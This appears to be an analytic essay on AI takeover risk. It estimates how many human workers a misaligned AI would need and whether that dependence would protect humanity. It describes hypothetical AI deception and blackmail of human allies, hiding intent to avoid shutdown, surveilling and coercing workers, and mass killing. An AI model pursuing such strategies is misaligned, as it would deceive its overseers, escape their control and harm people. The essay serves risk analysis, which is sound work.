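### How many people the argument covers

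The world has about 8.3 billion people. The table shows what share of them an AI would need under different estimates of the workforce.

| People needed | Share of the world's population | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 147,000 (runs and replaces the world's AI fleet, end of 2025) | 0.002% | 8.3 billion |
| 360,000 (the same, with suppliers) | 0.004% | 8.3 billion |
| 10 million | 0.12% | 8.29 billion |
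| 100 million | 1.2% | 8.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 12% | 7.3 billion |

Even in the bottom row, which matches Stross's upper bound for a whole industrial civilization, seven in eight people would not be needed. If an AI needed 10 million people, it would have to spare about 415 people for each one it needed to keep more than half of humanity safe.

These shares would be small even if the earlier counts were far too low. If the true workforce were ten times the 360,000 in the second row, it would still be 0.04% of humanity.

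### From needing some people to keeping most

An AI might have to keep many more people than it strictly needs, because workers have families and need food, medicine and a reasonably safe journey to work. A technician whose relatives have just died may flee, stop working or sabotage the equipment. The average household worldwide has about 3.5 people, so counting everyone in the workers' households could more than triple the figures in the table. Ten million workers would become about 35 million people, which is still only 0.42% of the world's population.

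Keeping whole countries in order would protect many more. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany have about 640 million people between them, or 7.7% of humanity. These countries also import raw materials and parts from many others, and an AI could easily misjudge which of those imports it could do without.

It would also be hard to identify the right people. No published list shows which engineer can fix a particular machine, or which small factory makes a part that nobody else makes. An AI could deal with this by keeping extra people. If it kept ten for every one it thought it needed, it would keep 100 million people instead of 10 million.

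Many ways of killing large numbers of people don't distinguish between those an AI needs and those it doesn't, which may be the best reason to think it would keep most people alive. Suppose a disaster kills people at random and the AI needs to keep at least 80% of its workforce. A disaster that left it enough workers would then also leave at least 80% of humanity alive, however small the workforce is, but it could still kill about 1.7 billion people.

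But deaths in a real disaster wouldn't be random. Chip factories and large data centers are concentrated in a few places, so a disaster elsewhere could kill a much larger share of humanity than of essential workers. An AI might also find ways to shield the workers it needed. The protection for everyone else depends on how precisely the AI could choose its victims, and a count of workers doesn't help estimate that.

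An AI that depends on people could also keep them alive without treating them well. *The AI apocalypse myth* compares AI's need for people to our need for plants and animals, which we grow and keep in large numbers. A commenter replied that this dependence has turned most of the animals on Earth into livestock, which is not a good outcome for them.

### A million helpers or a thousand

Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover.

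Which of her thresholds applies today depends on what the AI wants to keep running, and for how long:

| People needed | What they could keep running |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 | A 1 GW campus with its own gas turbines, until spare parts run out, with AI doing the desk work |
| About 5,000 | OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, without replacing anything |
| About 70,000 | A 1 GW campus and the smallest industry that could supply its replacement hardware |
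| About 360,000 | The world's AI fleet at the end of 2025, with replacements and suppliers |

If an AI needed its computers to run for only a few years, the number of workers required might therefore already be small enough to worry Cotra. To keep computing going for longer, the AI would need a chip industry, which takes too many people to recruit in secret.

A thousand people are about one in every eight million people alive. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, says an AI could recruit human allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them, or honestly promising to treat them better once it was in charge. The allies could then rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the AI's involvement hard to detect. But the post is about finding a few people for particular tasks, and staffing gas wells and pipelines would be harder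 to hide.

The workers also have to be both willing and skilled. A thousand volunteers chosen for their loyalty won't include many turbine mechanics, and most turbine mechanics wouldn't volunteer. AI coaching through an earpiece, if it worked, would make suitable workers easier to find, because the AI could recruit willing people first and then teach them the job.

### Could the workers protect everyone else?

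Workers who can stop the machines have some power over whoever controls them. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay on the personal blog borretti.me, argues that a group has power if it can use violence or withhold work, and if its members can coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food but could rarely act together because they were scattered and illiterate, whereas industrial workers could because they were literate and lived close to each other in cities.

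The formula doesn't include the number of workers, and a larger group doesn't always have more leverage. Con Edison, for example, kept the power on for nearly four weeks without its 8,500 locked-out workers. A few hundred engineers who were the only people able to repair a certain chipmaking machine would be much harder to replace.

Workers' leverage also depends on how quickly a work stoppage does damage. Power plant operators and data center technicians could shut down a campus within minutes, but other people could learn their jobs. Chip engineers are much harder to replace, but if they all stopped work, the fleet would shrink by only about 4% a year, so the AI would have years to train substitutes or give in. A small group would have the most leverage if it were both hard to replace and able to stop the machines immediately, but it isn't clear that any such group exists.

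The earpiece arrangement would reduce the bargaining power of nearly all these workers. If AI supplied the skill, almost any healthy adult could replace someone who refused to work. The AI would still need people, but no particular person could do it much harm by leaving.

Human workers would also find it difficult to act together. In the essay on borretti.me, the author expects AI to make surveillance cheap enough to assign a highly capable intelligence analyst to every person. At the earlier ratio of about 900 digital workers per human worker, watching every human worker full-time would take about 0.1% of the digital workers, if they were capable of the job. A small workforce can agree on a plan more easily than a large one, but it is also easier to watch, bribe or threaten.

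Even a successful strike might not help anyone outside the group. Workers would probably demand safety for themselves and their families first, and the AI could agree without giving up much. To protect the other 8 billion people, the workers would have to keep refusing to work until strangers were safe too, while the AI could hold their families hostage.

French strikes offer a more hopeful comparison. According to the essay, about 80% of the French economy is services, yet workers in the other 20% can paralyze the country with a strike. Office workers benefit from that power without having any of their own. Similarly, the rest of humanity might benefit if technicians and engineers refused to serve a hostile AI. They would have the best chance of succeeding early on, while employers and governments could still support them.

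### Sudden extinction

An AI's dependence on human workers is strong protection against it deliberately killing everyone at once in the next few years. This is true whether it needs a thousand people or 10 million, because killing everyone would kill the workers it needs to keep running.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, reached a similar view when his team looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that they concluded the AI would need four things: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last is necessary because the AI would still have to kill the survivors after society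 had collapsed.

Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the survivors were a random sample, they would include only about 15 of the 147,000 workers who sustain the world's AI fleet, so the AI would lose almost all of its workforce while humanity was still far from extinct.

Needing human workers doesn't protect people from an AI that makes a mistake, has no interest in its own future or obeys a person who wants everyone dead. It also protects only against extinction. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* accepted the post's argument against complete extinction in the short to medium term but said it didn't apply to wider disasters.

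### Mass death

An AI's need for human workers is weak protection against the death of a large part of humanity. It gives the AI a reason not to kill indiscriminately, but most people would have to rely on the AI being unable or unwilling to separate them from its workers.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. The author calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

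Many of the expected deaths come from industrial expansion after the takeover, when AIs might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of building on it. By then they would probably no longer need human workers. In cases where later expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, or about 2 billion. Many of those deaths could happen while the AI still depended on people.

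According to a Redwood Research post, weaker AIs might kill more people during a takeover because they would find it harder to win or hold power otherwise. But a weaker AI is also more likely to need human workers, and the post mentions that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. The number of workers needed affects only the incentive to spare people. An AI that needed a functioning economy of tens of millions of people would have more to lose from chaos than one that needed only a thousand people on a guarded campus.

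### Loss of control

AI systems' need for human workers would do little to keep people in control, because rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for essential physical work. Karnofsky counts it as a defeat for humanity if AIs enslave people or forcibly contain them, and either outcome would leave a workforce alive.

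The Existential Risk Observatory makes this its main objection to Vermeer. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of its population of 9 million. The surrender shows that a conqueror can take a country and nearly all its workers by making resistance seem pointless. The death toll doesn't measure how much force conquest takes, because it doesn't account for the earlier days of fighting or the German army already in the country.

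Before a takeover, dependence is valuable to people because it lets them turn the machines off. In AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, an AI could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027 but holds back because people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it gains power by becoming a trusted adviser to officials and giving them excellent advice. In that story, dependence delays open conflict and changes how the AI takes control, but people lose control anyway.

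The fewer workers an AI needs, the less that need protects people. An AI that needs hundreds of thousands of workers in many countries has to keep their governments and employers cooperating, so people have many chances to notice and object. If it needs only a thousand, it can keep running even if nearly everyone else stops cooperating.

### How long the protection lasts

An AI that needs human workers has a reason to delay anything that would kill them, so the number it needs mostly affects timing. That reason weakens as machines take over the work and disappears when no workers are needed. In the comments on *The AI apocalypse myth*, even its author agreed that AIs would eventually stop needing humans, though he expected this to take a long time and hoped the AIs would be kind by then. Another commenter pointed out that Uber tried to develop self-driving cars while it still needed human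 drivers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the AI could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be fairly easy for a superintelligence, since humans built an industrial civilization from nothing. Even if they are right, the AI would need people at first, and how long it needed them would depend on how quickly it got the new machines working.

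AI 2027 puts this period in 2028, when its AI directs human factory workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month. Cityview (2025), a Des Moines magazine, quotes the scenario's darkest ending, in which the AI kills humanity in mid-2030, after people have realized that they are obsolete. Eighteen months of production at that rate would have made 18 million robots by then. At the earlier rate of three jobs per robot, they could do 54 million jobs, enough to replace even a workforce in the tens of millions.

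A million robots a month is about 750 times the 2025 production rate for humanoids, although the scenario includes other kinds of robots. If production grows more slowly, the size of the workforce matters more. A production rate that could replace a few hundred thousand workers in months would take decades to replace tens of millions. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient are therefore also forecasts of when this protection would end.

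Whether AIs would keep people alive after that is a separate dispute. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that keeping 8 billion people alive would take 800 GW, about 100 watts each. That would be trivial for an AI that could harvest the energy of stars, but they don't expect it to spare even that much unless it cared about the outcome. The Redwood Research post estimates that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. It gives about a 70% chance that AIs would have some small motivation to do this and that it would be enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. One reader put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10–15%.
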